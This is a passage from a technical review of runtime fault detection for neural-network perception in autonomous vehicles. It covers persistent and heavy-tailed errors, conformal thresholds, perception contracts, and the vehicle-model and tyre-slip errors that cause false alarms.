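Assuming independence can also make a false object seem almost certain to be real. In another KITTI scene, the detector reported a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles as one vehicle in several frames, each time with a confidence of only about 0.15. Motro and Ghosh calculate that a tracker treating four such reports as independent could put the probability that the vehicle was real at 99.8%.

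A modified tracker that allows for both kinds of persistence was tested on 281 vehicles in ten KITTI scenes. The table gives a tracking score that starts at 100 and falls with misses, false reports and confused identities.

| Detector | Both kinds of persistence | Without persistent misses | Without persistent false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lidar network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| Simple lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
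| Camera network with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Allowing for persistent false objects improved the scores for all three detectors, while allowing for persistent misses made little difference. The detectors are old, so the scores are weak evidence of the failure rates of current ones. But the reason for the persistence still applies, because a newer network also receives nearly the same input from one frame to the next.

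An engineer can handle persistent errors by adding them to the state, so that the filter estimates them along with the vehicle's motion. Motro and Ghosh did this for their camera network's distance estimates, giving each object its own constant bias. However, this method can hide faults. If a lane filter estimates a heading bias, that estimate will absorb the error from a twisted camera mount, and the residual will return to zero. To detect the fault, the engineer would then have to set a limit on the estimated bias itself.

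A simpler remedy is to measure the scatter of the one-second sum on recorded drives instead of calculating it from single frames. In the lane example, this raises the three-sigma threshold to 0.43 m, which is too high to detect the twisted mount.

### Rare large errors

A distribution has heavy tails if large errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation. Suppose a network's errors have the assumed standard deviation in 99% of frames and five times that in the other 1%. The overall standard deviation is only 11% larger than assumed, which an engineer could easily overlook. The alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.8% with the threshold at 9.21, and from one alarm an hour to about 460 with the threshold at 22.4.

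Valentin and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption on the grounds that corner errors come from several independent sources, such as camera noise, lighting and limited image resolution. The sum of many small independent errors tends towards a Gaussian distribution. This argument works well for the middle of the distribution but poorly for its tails, because mistaking a marking for the end of the runway is a single large error.

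The test set is also too small to settle the question. Even if none of the 1,261 healthy images had exceeded a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.24% at 95% confidence. At 20 Hz, that would be about 170 false alarms an hour.

Rare large errors also make it harder to define a false alarm. If a gyro's noise occasionally triggers the test, the alarm is a nuisance. But if a lane network in its normal, "healthy" state is wrong by 0.3 m in one frame in a thousand, an alarm on that frame is useful, because the monitor is meant to detect such errors. Before counting false alarms, the engineer therefore has to decide how large a perception error the car can tolerate. Aviation does this with an alert limit, the largest position error acceptable for a given operation.

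### Thresholds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a Gaussian distribution. The engineer collects n healthy frames, calculates the test statistic for each and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 frames and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th value.

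The method works because a new healthy frame is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. This requires the old and new frames to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The statistic doesn't have to follow a chi-squared distribution, nor does the covariance in it have to be right.

Low false-alarm rates require a lot of calibration data. The threshold's rank in the formula can't exceed n, the number of calibration frames, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A target of one false alarm an hour at 20 Hz therefore requires about 72,000 frames, and the threshold is the largest value among them. The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of this size, there is about a one in seven chance that the true rate is more than two false alarms an hour.

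One hour of driving produces 72,000 frames, but they aren't exchangeable with frames from a different drive. If errors last for about a second, the hour contains only about 3,600 separate examples. Collecting 72,000 frames at one per second would take 20 hours of driving, on the same mix of roads and in the same conditions the car will meet later.

Another option is to treat each drive as a single sample and record only its largest statistic. This allows errors to persist within a drive, as long as the drives are exchangeable. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a one-hour drive below 10%, nine recorded one-hour drives are enough in principle. The threshold would be the highest value recorded across all nine, which could be very high.

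Setting the threshold at the largest residual in the calibration data is riskier for networks than for gyros. If the network followed a tar seam once during calibration and nobody noticed, the residual from that mistake could become the threshold, and the monitor would not flag similar mistakes. To prevent this, someone has to compare the calibration drives with surveyed positions and remove the unacceptable errors. Even with clean data, a threshold set this way limits only false alarms and gives no guarantee about missed faults.

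Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to the keypoints themselves, building a region around each point and carrying these regions through to the estimated position. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, who mention this work, note that aviation requires an explicit list of possible faults and a share of the risk for each, which this kind of guarantee doesn't include.

### Tuning on the measurements that passed

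When a filter uses q for gating, engineers often check or adjust it with the innovations that passed. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, shows that this biases the result even if the filter's model is perfect. Without a gate, the average of q equals the number of outputs, which is two for the lane network. Removing the largest values lowers the average of those that remain. If the gate accepts a share p of healthy measurements, the new average is

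2 [1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p]

This gives 1.907 for a 99% gate, with its threshold of 9.21, and 1.685 for a 95% gate.

An automatic tuning rule designed for an average q of two will treat an average below two as a sign that the filter is too cautious, and reduce the assumed noise. The smaller covariance makes q larger, so the gate rejects more healthy measurements, which lowers the average again. In Or's simulation of a target moving at nearly constant speed, with 1,200 runs of 120 steps and a 95% gate, the tuning rule reduced the noise covariance to 0.80 of its true value. The filter then rejected 9% of the measurements, compared with 6.4% when the covariance was fixed at the correct value.

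Dividing q by the factor in square brackets corrects the average. With this correction, the tuned covariance ended at 1.04 times its true value. The average position error was also lower, but the two versions' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for that benefit is weaker.

Matching detections to objects reduces the innovations further. If two candidates lie within a 95% gate and the tracker chooses the nearer one, Or's calculation gives an average of 0.91, less than half the usual value. The calculation assumes that both candidates scatter around the prediction as the true measurement would. In traffic, the second candidate usually belongs to another vehicle and may lie anywhere in the gate, so the reduction is probably smaller.

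Or's correction assumes that the rejected measurements are the tail of a Gaussian distribution. For a perception network, they also include most of the serious mistakes, and a tuning rule that excludes them can't reveal heavy tails. It is therefore better to log every innovation before the gate and inspect the rejected ones separately.

### Filters with learned corrections

Some recent filters use a neural network to adjust the Kalman gain, which can reduce the estimation error when the model is imperfect. However, the innovation covariance S may then no longer describe the innovations, and the chi-squared test loses its basis. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, keep the two consistent. Their network corrects the covariance C between the state and the measurement, and a factor L of the measurement noise. The filter then calculates

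S = Cᵀ P⁻¹ C + L Lᵀ

and the gain K = C S⁻¹. Whatever corrections the network makes, P, C and S together form a valid covariance matrix, so the gain and the innovation test rest on the same statistical model.

The filter was tested on a simulated vehicle that measured its distance and direction to three beacons. The measurement noise was correlated with disturbances to the vehicle's motion, and none of the filters compared modeled this correlation. In the two measurement directions that the correlation affected, q should have averaged two. It averaged 1.945 with this filter, 1.419 with a learned gain and 1.493 with an extended Kalman filter.

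Kim and colleagues added faults of 9 to 11 standard deviations to all three direction measurements at random times and used a 99% gate on all six measurements.

| Filter | Faults detected | Healthy measurements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent learned corrections | 93.7% | 2.5% |
| Learned gain | 81.4% | 8.3% |
| Extended Kalman filter | 83.9% | 3.8% |

The consistent filter was clearly the best of the three, but it still rejected 2.5% of healthy measurements, when the gate should reject only 1%. Missed faults may explain some of the excess, because a filter that accepts a wrong measurement makes worse predictions for the healthy ones that follow. The simulated noise was Gaussian and independent over time, so the experiment supports using the method to correct a filter but does not show that it can handle the persistent, heavy-tailed errors of a camera network.

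## When the network's output is not a known function of the vehicle's state

A conventional sensor obeys y = Cx plus noise, with a known C. A perception network obeys something closer to

y = h(x, c)

where c stands for the conditions around the car, from the light to a lorry hiding half the lane line. Nobody can write h down as an equation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, add that a learned perception module generally has no specification either, so a tester can't say which outputs are acceptable in a given state.

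When the network's output h(x, c) depends on conditions c, such as rain, as well as the vehicle's state x, subtracting Cx from it leaves h(x, c) − Cx in the residual. This term can last as long as the rain does, so it isn't noise. It also isn't a fault as long as the car can tolerate an error of that size.

### The same offset on a dry and a wet road

Suppose, with illustrative figures throughout, that a car is 0.20 m to the left of the lane centre. On a dry road, the healthy network outputs 0.20 m on average, with a scatter of 0.05 m. On a wet road, reflections beside the paint raise the average to 0.28 m and the scatter to 0.12 m. A satellite receiver and a lane-level map provide a second estimate of the offset, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. The monitor raises an alarm when the two estimates differ by more than a fixed threshold.

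| Threshold | Healthy dry frames above it | Healthy wet frames above it | Dry frames with a 0.3 m error above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.06% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.48 m | Practically none | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The 0.20 m threshold works well on the dry road but produces three or four false alarms a second on the wet one. Raising it to 0.48 m stops the false alarms, but the monitor then misses almost every 0.3 m error on the dry road.

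A network that estimates its own uncertainty could account for the wider scatter but not for the 0.08 m shift, because the standard tests assume that errors average zero when there is no fault. The shift also depends on conditions, so when the car drives off the wet road into a dry tunnel, the reported offset changes by 0.08 m although the car has not moved sideways.

The car could keep two thresholds and switch between them when the wipers turn on or off. That helps with rain, but a lane network also responds to low sun, fresh tar, shadows and painted-over markings, and few of these have a dedicated sensor.

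### Perception error models

Engineers may be able to describe a network's errors even if they can't describe the network itself. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) proposed a perception error model that takes the true list of objects around a car and returns the list that the perception system would have reported, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. The proposed model has separate parts for how errors develop over time, vary between zones around the car, and depend on conditions such as fog or light.

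In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such a model to real data. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes scenes through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the human annotations. They then divided the surroundings into cells 10 m deep and 30 degrees wide, and sorted the objects in each cell into four groups by how much of each was visible.

For each combination of cell and visibility, the model has seven parameters. Two belong to a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states are "detected" and "missed", and the two parameters are the probabilities that the object is detected next time after a detection and after a miss. The other five describe a Gaussian error in the object's distance and direction. The distance error is a ratio, so a 5% error is 1 m at 20 m and 2.5 m at 50 m.

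A residual test could use these numbers directly. It would subtract the average error for the object's cell, use that cell's covariance in the innovation test, and allow for a certain share of missed detections. The threshold would then be looser for a pedestrian half hidden at 40 m than for a van in full view at 10 m.

One obstacle is that the fitted conditions do not include weather or light, although the 2020 proposal allowed for them. A grid reaching 100 m already has 480 combinations of cell and visibility, and adding ten kinds of weather would make 4,800. Even without weather, some cells held so little data that Piazzoni and colleagues had to use data from neighbouring cells. Another obstacle is that the annotations come only twice a second, so the fitted chain describes changes over half a second rather than between consecutive camera frames.

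A further difficulty is that the model produces a report from an object's true position and visibility, whereas a monitor must infer these from the report. The monitor can look up the cell for the object's expected position, but it has to rely on a guess about how much of the object is hidden.

Piazzoni and colleagues built the model for a different purpose, to test driving software in simulation without simulating the sensors. In 500 runs with a pedestrian stepping into the road, a car with the camera's error model came within 1 m of the pedestrian 99.2% of the time, while a car with the lidar's error model never did. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar, and the researchers attribute the difference to the camera's large position errors. A test that checked only for missed detections would therefore have overlooked the main problem. They acknowledge that proper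 validation would need physical tests, so it is still unclear how closely the simulated behaviour matches that of a real car.

### Missed detections as random switching

Control engineers have begun to put the same kinds of error into the equations of a vehicle. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the single measurement equation with a family of them:

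y(k) = C_i x(k) + D_i w(k) + E_i v(k)

The index i is the current mode of the perception system, which switches at random according to a Markov chain. The term w is Gaussian noise, and v is a bias of unknown but limited size. The matrices D_i and E_i set how strongly w and v act in each mode.

Their example is a car following another. The state is the deviation from the desired gap and the difference in speed. In normal operation, C is the identity matrix. When the network misses the car ahead, the entry of C for the gap becomes zero, so the reported deviation contains only noise and bias, as if the gap were exactly right. In their simulation, the car starts 5 m too far back. At that distance, each miss would make the residual jump by 5 m in a test that assumed the normal C. Once the car had reached the desired gap, a miss would not change the residual.

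Yan and colleagues use the model to design controllers that stay stable despite the misses. They don't build a fault detector, but one based on the model could still rely on three useful assumptions.

A monitor could compare each report with the prediction for every mode and raise an alarm only if no prediction fits. A brief miss would then count as normal.

It could also raise an alarm when a miss lasts too long. In their simulation, which runs at 100 frames a second, a miss starts about twelve times a second and continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.7. About one miss in 31,000 lasts 0.3 s or more, so an alarm set at 0.3 s would sound about once every 43 minutes on a healthy system.

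The limit on bias determines how much the threshold must rise. In the offset relation r1 of the lane example, three standard deviations of noise come to 0.21 m. If the offset may also carry a bias of up to 0.1 m in either direction, and this bias can change freely between frames, the threshold has to rise by 0.2 m to 0.41 m. If the bias is known to change by at most 0.01 m per frame, 0.22 m is enough. For this residual, a limit on how fast the bias changes therefore allows a much lower threshold than a limit on its size.

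All of this depends on knowing the switching probabilities. If fog raised the chance that a miss continues from 0.7 to 0.8, the alarm at 0.3 s would sound about once a minute instead of once every 43 minutes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in a companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. They assume that the switching rates and the noise covariance are known, and concede that both may vary with weather, traffic and light. The unknown conditions c therefore still affect the model, but through the probabilities instead of the measurement map, and a designer can at least measure their effect on those probabilities one road and one season at a time.

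The errors in the car-following simulation are also mild. The noise and bias in the reported gap are about 1 cm each, far smaller than the position errors that Buerkle's monitor could detect. Every error in the model belongs to one of the listed modes, and there is no separate mode for a network that reports a plausible distance to the wrong vehicle.

### Perception contracts and their preimages

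For each state x, a perception contract gives the set M(x) of possible outputs, without assigning probabilities within the scene. The contract must satisfy two conditions, which Li and colleagues define roughly as follows.

**Conformance.** For every state and every set of conditions that the contract covers, the network's actual output h(x, c) lies in M(x).

**Correctness.** If the controller received any output from M(x) instead of the network's own, the vehicle would still meet its safety requirement.

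A larger M(x) makes conformance easier, but the controller then has to cope with larger errors in the reports. For the lane network above, a contract that allows three standard deviations either way on a dry road permits reports within 0.15 m of the truth. A contract that also covers the wet road has to permit reports from 0.28 m too low to 0.44 m too high.

Li and colleagues learn contracts from samples. They fit one function for the centre of M(x) and another for its radius, choosing the radius so that a set share of the sampled outputs falls inside. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sampled share can be from the true one, then gives the number of samples n:

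n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the two shares and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. At 99% confidence, n is about 23,000 for a gap of one percentage point and 2.3 million for a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. The bound is guaranteed only for the mixture of states and conditions from which the samples came.

Their method also searches for the conditions under which a contract can be correct. It splits the range of conditions, learns a new contract for each piece, and discards the pieces where the requirement fails. For an aircraft landing by camera, the method identified a low sun as a possible danger.

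While a vehicle is driving, the monitor doesn't know x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract round. The preimage of a report y is the set of all states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

If the network satisfies the contract, the true state is in this set. When the network reports an offset of 0.5 m, the true offset is between 0.35 m and 0.65 m under the dry-road contract, and between 0.06 m and 0.78 m under the contract for both roads.

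### An alarm from two sets

Contracts and preimages can be used to build a residual check that doesn't need a known measurement map. The derivation below uses the published definitions but is not a result from either paper.

Let X(k) be a set that certainly contains the vehicle's state at step k. The vehicle model carries every state in it forward, together with every disturbance d within some stated limits:

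X_pred(k+1) = all values of A x + B u(k) + d, with x in X(k)

If the model and the limits are right, the true state at step k+1 is in X_pred(k+1). When the report y(k+1) arrives, conformance puts the true state in M⁻¹(y(k+1)) as well. The two sets must then have at least one state in common. The monitor raises an alarm when they have none:

X_pred(k+1) ∩ M⁻¹(y(k+1)) = ∅

Otherwise, the states in both sets become X(k+1), and the process repeats.

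In the opening example, suppose the offset was within 0.05 m of zero one second ago and the heading was within 0.005 rad. Over 25 m of road, the heading adds up to 0.125 m, so with a perfect gyro the car must now be within 0.175 m of the centre. The network reports 0.5 m. If the monitor uses only the offset, the dry-road preimage starts at 0.35 m and doesn't reach the predicted set, so the monitor raises an alarm. The preimage for both roads starts at 0.06 m and overlaps the predicted set, so the monitor misses the drift. If the road is known to be dry, the monitor can use the narrower contract.

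An ordinary threshold is the special case where M(x) is the set of values within a distance b of Cx and the predicted set contains only x. The alarm condition is then |y − Cx| > b.

Related checks exist for systems with a known sensor model. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, designed an observer that calculates lower and upper bounds for each state while the system runs, and tried it on adaptive cruise control. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) also predicts an interval for each sensor output and uses it to test for faults. In that work the network is the controller and a fixed matrix C links the state to the sensors, whereas for learned perception the contract replaces C.

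Unlike the chi-squared test, the set-based check doesn't require errors to be Gaussian or independent from frame to frame. An error that persists for a minute is acceptable as long as the output stays inside M(x). The drawback is that the check treats every output in M(x) as equally likely, so it can't add up weak evidence as a cumulative sum does.

It also still misses a drift with a matching heading, because the set X(k) moves with the drift until it no longer contains the car.

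### Forty-five unsafe drives

Miao and colleagues used preimages to correct a car's behaviour instead of raising an alarm. Their car, simulated in CARLA, had to stay in its lane and behind another vehicle. One network located the vehicle ahead and another located the lane lines. With a depth camera, the two networks supplied the heading error, lane offset and distance to the vehicle ahead.

The correction first finds the states that could have produced the network's output (the preimage) and keeps those from which a safe control action still exists. It then picks the riskiest of these, the one closest to a collision or to the edge of the lane, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. If the network estimates a gap of 30 m and the preimage runs from 22 m to 34 m, the car behaves as it would at 22 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the network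 conforms to the contract and a controller with perfect perception would have been safe.

The 54 test scenarios combined three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks, it completed only nine safely, all in clear weather. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of rain and fog, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. These runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so much slower driving does not explain the improvement.

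Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had fallen outside the learned preimage. The preimage is the set of answers that a Bayesian neural network gives over repeated runs. The answers differ because the network's weights are random. The researchers trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports from three hours of simulated driving. In scenarios outside the training data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

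Non-conformance may be only part of the explanation. With the same networks, tracks and weather, the controller based on simple steering geometry recovered in all 15 of its unsafe scenarios, while a version of the widely used Pure Pursuit controller recovered in only six. Either Pure Pursuit steered the car into states where the contract was poor, or it left less room for error when the contract failed. In both cases, average conformance is a poor guide to whether a particular car will be safe.

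The same preimages would need more work before a monitor could use them to raise alarms. A finite set of sampled states can miss the predicted set by chance, so the monitor would have to fill in the space between the samples. And if the true state lies outside the preimage in 8.8% of frames, the guarantee against false alarms doesn't hold for nearly two frames a second at 20 Hz.

### Unfamiliar scenes

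One objection to a learned contract is that it holds only for scenes like those in the training data. It is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where a check on perception matters most.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a small quadcopter that estimated the position of a landing pad from a printed marker. A neural network, trained on 5,000 measurements, then drew an ellipsoid around the estimate that was meant to contain the pad. If the ellipsoid was too large, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten trials, but failed in nine of ten when the researchers replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny fixed one.

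They then changed one software setting, the number of images held in the camera's buffer. With one image, as in training, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. With three it missed in 2.05%, and with five in 11.05%. Each test had only about 300 measurements, so the lowest figure is rough, but the trend is clear. The scene was the same in each test, but with a larger buffer the images were older by the time the quadcopter used them, and the learned bound could not account for the delay.

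The objection is more serious for a correction than for an alarm. Miao's method needs the true state to be in the preimage, and if it isn't, the car may act on a state that is safer than the real one. Suppose instead that an alarm uses the same contract, and an unfamiliar scene makes the network report an offset that is wrong by a metre. A contract that is too narrow gives a small preimage around the wrong value, which is less likely to overlap the predicted states, so the alarm is more likely to sound. The engineer can no longer guarantee that a healthy network never triggers the alarm, but the alarm arguably should sound when the network leaves its known behaviour.

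The monitor can fail to raise an alarm when the network's output is wrong. If the error grows slowly, the narrow preimage can overlap the edge of the predicted set while excluding the true state. The monitor then discards the true state and continues with a set that looks precise but is wrong. Later, correct outputs may trigger the alarm.

Stating the conditions that a contract covers reduces this risk. A car can calculate the sun's height from the time and its position, and detect rain with its wiper sensor. It could stop relying on a contract when the sun's height or the rain is outside the tested range, as the landing study's result on low sun would suggest. Miao and colleagues assume that experts can list the dominant conditions, but admit that finding all of them can be complex. Experts would probably not have listed the camera buffer, for example.

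### Networks that already know how the car is moving

Some perception systems combine camera and gyro data before the monitor can compare them, much as a tracker combines detections with its motion model. If the network receives the yaw rate as an input, the heading it reports may depend as much on the gyro as on the image.

A simple model shows the effect. Let z be the heading that the image alone would give, and suppose the network blends it with the heading predicted from its last report and the gyro:

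report = (1 − g) × prediction + g × z

The heading relation r2 subtracts the same prediction from the report, which leaves

r2 = g × (z − prediction)

With g = 1, the camera is independent. With g = 0.1, a tar seam that turns the apparent lane by 0.02 rad shifts r2 by only 0.002 rad in the first frame. A gyro fault is also harder to detect, because a bias of 0.01 rad/s pulls the reported heading along with it. Over the first second, r2 shifts only about 60% as much as it would with an independent camera.

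If g were known and constant, the engineer could lower the threshold to match, since the noise shrinks as well, but a trained network has no fixed, known g. It may well learn to rely on the image in good light and on the gyro in glare, because that reduces its average error. In the worst case g falls to zero, so the report copies the prediction and r2 is exactly zero whatever the road looks like.

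Published systems contain milder forms of this dependence. Sun's quadcopter used its own measured position and attitude to convert the camera's estimate into room coordinates, so an error in either measurement carried over into the perceived position of the pad. Poor synchronisation between the camera and those measurements was the main source of perception error. The marker detector was not a neural network, so this example shows how motion data can enter a perception output, but not how much weight a network would give them. In the companion paper by Yan and colleagues, the system keeps using an estimate of relative speed after it loses sight of the car ahead, on the assumption that the car holds its speed. A residual that checked this estimate against constant speed could be comparing the assumption with itself.

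The networks in Miao's simulation worked from camera images and, as described, had no access to the car's speed or yaw rate. If a network does have access, an engineer can test for dependence by replaying recorded images with an altered gyro signal and measuring how much the network's output changes.

That test isn't enough for a network that processes several frames at once, because such a network can learn from its training drives how cars usually move. Shifting the recorded images sideways by the equivalent of half a metre from one frame to the next would show whether it has. If it hasn't, its output will jump at once. If the output moves gradually to the new value over ten frames, the network is smoothing it, and a single-frame residual will understate sudden errors by about a factor of ten.

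## When the vehicle model is wrong

A residual compares perception with a prediction, so a wrong prediction can produce the same residual as a wrong perception output. The fourth premise, that the vehicle model is right, failed in the opening example because the road was curved. Cars also deviate from their models on perfectly mapped roads, mostly because of their tyres.

### The bicycle model

Engineers usually predict a car's sideways motion with the single-track model, also called the bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and ignores roll, pitch and the sideways slope of the road. Let V be the sideways speed of the centre of mass, m the mass and J the moment of inertia about the vertical axis. The front and rear tyres push sideways with forces F_f and F_r, at distances l_f and l_r from the centre of mass. Then

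m (dV/dt + v ω) = F_f + F_r

J dω/dt = l_f F_f − l_r F_r

These two equations are Newton's laws, and their least reliable terms are the tyre forces. A rolling tyre produces a sideways force when it travels at a small angle, called the slip angle α, to the direction it points. The simplest tyre model makes the force proportional to that angle, F = C α, where C is the cornering stiffness.

In a steady turn of radius R, a car with wheelbase L then needs a front-wheel angle of

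δ = (L/R) (1 + v²/v_c²)

The characteristic speed v_c is the speed at which the car needs twice the steering angle that geometry alone would require. It depends on the tyres and on where the weight sits:

v_c² = C_f C_r L² / [m (l_r C_r − l_f C_f)]

For example, suppose a 1,500 kg car has a 3 m wheelbase, a centre of mass 1.3 m behind the front axle, and axle stiffnesses of 100,000 N/rad at the front and 120,000 N/rad at the rear. Its characteristic speed is 31 m/s. The steering residual r3 in the isolation example left out the v² term. Without that term, the predicted yaw rate for this car at 25 m/s is 64% too high. On the 600 m bend, this error produces a false residual of 0.027 rad/s, nearly three times the gyro bias of 0.01 rad/s in the isolation example.

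Including the term helps only while v_c is right. If 200 kg of passengers sit half a metre ahead of the rear axle and the tyre stiffnesses don't change, v_c rises to 38 m/s, and the same steering angle turns the car about 15% faster.

The linear rule also has no upper limit, whereas a real tyre can't push harder than its grip allows. That limit is the friction coefficient μ times the vertical load N. The Dugoff tyre model, a fairly simple refinement, keeps the linear rule until the tyre uses half its grip. Beyond that, for a tyre that is neither braking nor driving,

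F = μN [1 − μN / (4 C α)]

Half the grip corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g on a dry road with μ close to 1, but only 0.1 g on snow with μ = 0.2. A car taking the 600 m bend at 25 m/s exceeds 0.1 g.

### A healthy camera blamed for tyre slip

The offset relation r1 uses no steering angle, but it assumes that the car moves in the direction it points. Without tyre slip, that is true at the middle of the rear axle, so suppose the network reports the offset there. The car above takes a left-hand bend of 350 m radius at 25 m/s, a sideways acceleration of only 0.18 g. The rear tyres must supply a sideways force of about 1,160 N, which requires a slip angle of 0.0097 rad. To keep its rear axle in the middle of the lane, the car has to point 0.0097 rad into the bend.

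The camera network reports all this correctly, with a constant offset and a heading of 0.0097 rad. In r1, however, that heading implies that the car should be moving left at 0.24 m/s. The one-second sum shifts by 0.24 m and crosses its three-sigma threshold of 0.228 m. The heading relation r2 stays at zero, because the gyro measures the turn regardless of how the tyres behave. A large r1 with the other residuals near zero is what a constant camera heading error produces, and the size matches a mount twisted by 0.01 rad almost exactly, even though the mount is straight.

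An engineer can subtract the slip that the linear bicycle model predicts. On the dry bend, this removes the false residual except for any part caused by error in the tyre stiffness. On snow with μ = 0.2, the Dugoff formula gives a slip angle of 0.030 rad, three times the linear value. The correction still removes only 0.24 m of a 0.74 m shift, and the remaining half metre is as large as the drift caused by the tar seam.

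### How far real driving departs from the models

*Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) measured these departures on an Audi A6 estate. It cites earlier authors who treated the bicycle model with linear tyres as valid up to either 0.4 g or 0.2 g. Its data came from city streets in Braunschweig and a test track where the car reached 1 g, with a precise satellite and inertial system as the reference.

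They compared four models: three bicycle models, with linear, Dugoff and Pacejka tyres, and a four-wheel model with Pacejka tyres. The Pacejka formula fits measured tyre curves closely but needs many parameters. Every 0.02 s, they reset each model to the car's true state so that errors could not accumulate, then predicted one step ahead and recorded the error. The test covered 28 drives totalling about 45 minutes.

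They then put each model into an extended Kalman filter and compared the four filters with a learned observer, a recurrent neural network that estimates the car's speeds and yaw rate from the last 50 sets of accelerometer, steering, wheel-speed and gyro readings. The table gives the average error in sideways speed, in m/s, separately for drives with peak sideways acceleration below 0.5 g and above it.

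| Model | One step, below 0.5 g | One step, above 0.5 g | Observer, below 0.5 g | Observer, above 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, linear tyres | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| Bicycle, Dugoff tyres | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle, Pacejka tyres | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Four wheels, Pacejka tyres | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Learned observer | – | – | 0.016 | 0.06 |

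The tyre model mattered more than the number of wheels. One-step yaw-rate errors hardly changed between the two groups, rising from 0.010 to 0.011 rad/s with linear tyres.

The 0.5 g limit is approximate, because no drive in the comparison peaked between 4.1 and 4.9 m/s² and the change could lie anywhere in that gap. Drives in the upper group also include plenty of gentle driving, which brings their average error below the error at the peaks.

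For the lane check, the observer columns are more useful. If an error in sideways speed lasts one second, the predicted offset is wrong by the same number of metres. With linear tyres, that is 0.035 m in gentle driving, about half the noise in the one-second sum. Above 0.5 g it is 0.15 m, twice the noise. At 25 m/s, a car reaches 0.5 g on a bend of about 127 m radius. No motorway has a bend that tight, but an emergency swerve can easily exceed 0.5 g, so the check is least reliable when a wrong lane position would do the most harm.

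### Relations that survive a range of models

If the exact model is unknown, an engineer can look for parity relations that hold approximately for every plausible model. Lou and colleagues rank these relations by reliability. They object to building a detector from one overall model because that mixes relations of very different reliability.

In their two-sensor example, where y2 = a·y1, suppose the engineer knows only that a lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The fault-free readings then fill a narrow wedge instead of a line. No weighted sum of the readings is zero throughout the wedge, so the best weights give the distance from a line near its middle.

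The general method starts from a finite list of candidate models. For each model, the engineer builds the tall matrix O from the parity construction and scales it so that typical states have about the same size in every direction. Placing these matrices side by side gives a wide matrix Z. A singular value decomposition of Z finds a set of perpendicular weight vectors, each with a singular value. The square of each singular value is the sum of the squared residuals that its weight vector leaves over all the columns of Z. A small singular value therefore marks a relation whose residual stays near zero whichever candidate is true.

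Suppose a third sensor duplicates the first, so y3 = y1, and the candidates are a = 1.8 and a = 2.2. The decomposition ranks the relation y3 − y1 first, with a singular value of zero, because it holds for any a. Next comes

y2 − 1.007 (y1 + y3)

with a singular value of 0.16. This compares the second sensor with roughly twice the average of the other two. The last direction has a singular value of 3.5 and is useless as a check.

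One decomposition ranks all the relations, whereas Chow and Willsky's 1984 method needed a separate, much harder optimisation for each one. The engineer can also weight the candidates by how likely they are, for example by giving dry roads more weight than snow.

But the most robust relation may not detect the fault that matters. In the example, y3 − y1 is perfectly robust but cannot reveal a fault in the second sensor. The ranking also minimises an average over the listed candidates, so one unlikely candidate can still produce a large false residual, and an unlisted candidate can produce an even larger one.

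### Filters that follow the speed

The bicycle model's matrices contain the car's speed, so a filter designed for one speed is wrong at another. The car measures speed continuously, unlike friction and load, so a filter can adjust its coefficients to match.

van der Ploeg, Silvas and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Fault Estimation for a Class of Discrete-Time Linear Parameter-Varying Systems*, recalculate the weights of a parity-type filter at every time step. The new weights must cancel the state and the unmeasured disturbances at the recent speeds, and among the weights that do so, the method favours those that respond strongly to the fault. An approximate formula replaces the search for the best weights. Each update took 0.08 ms in their test, less than a hundredth of the time step.

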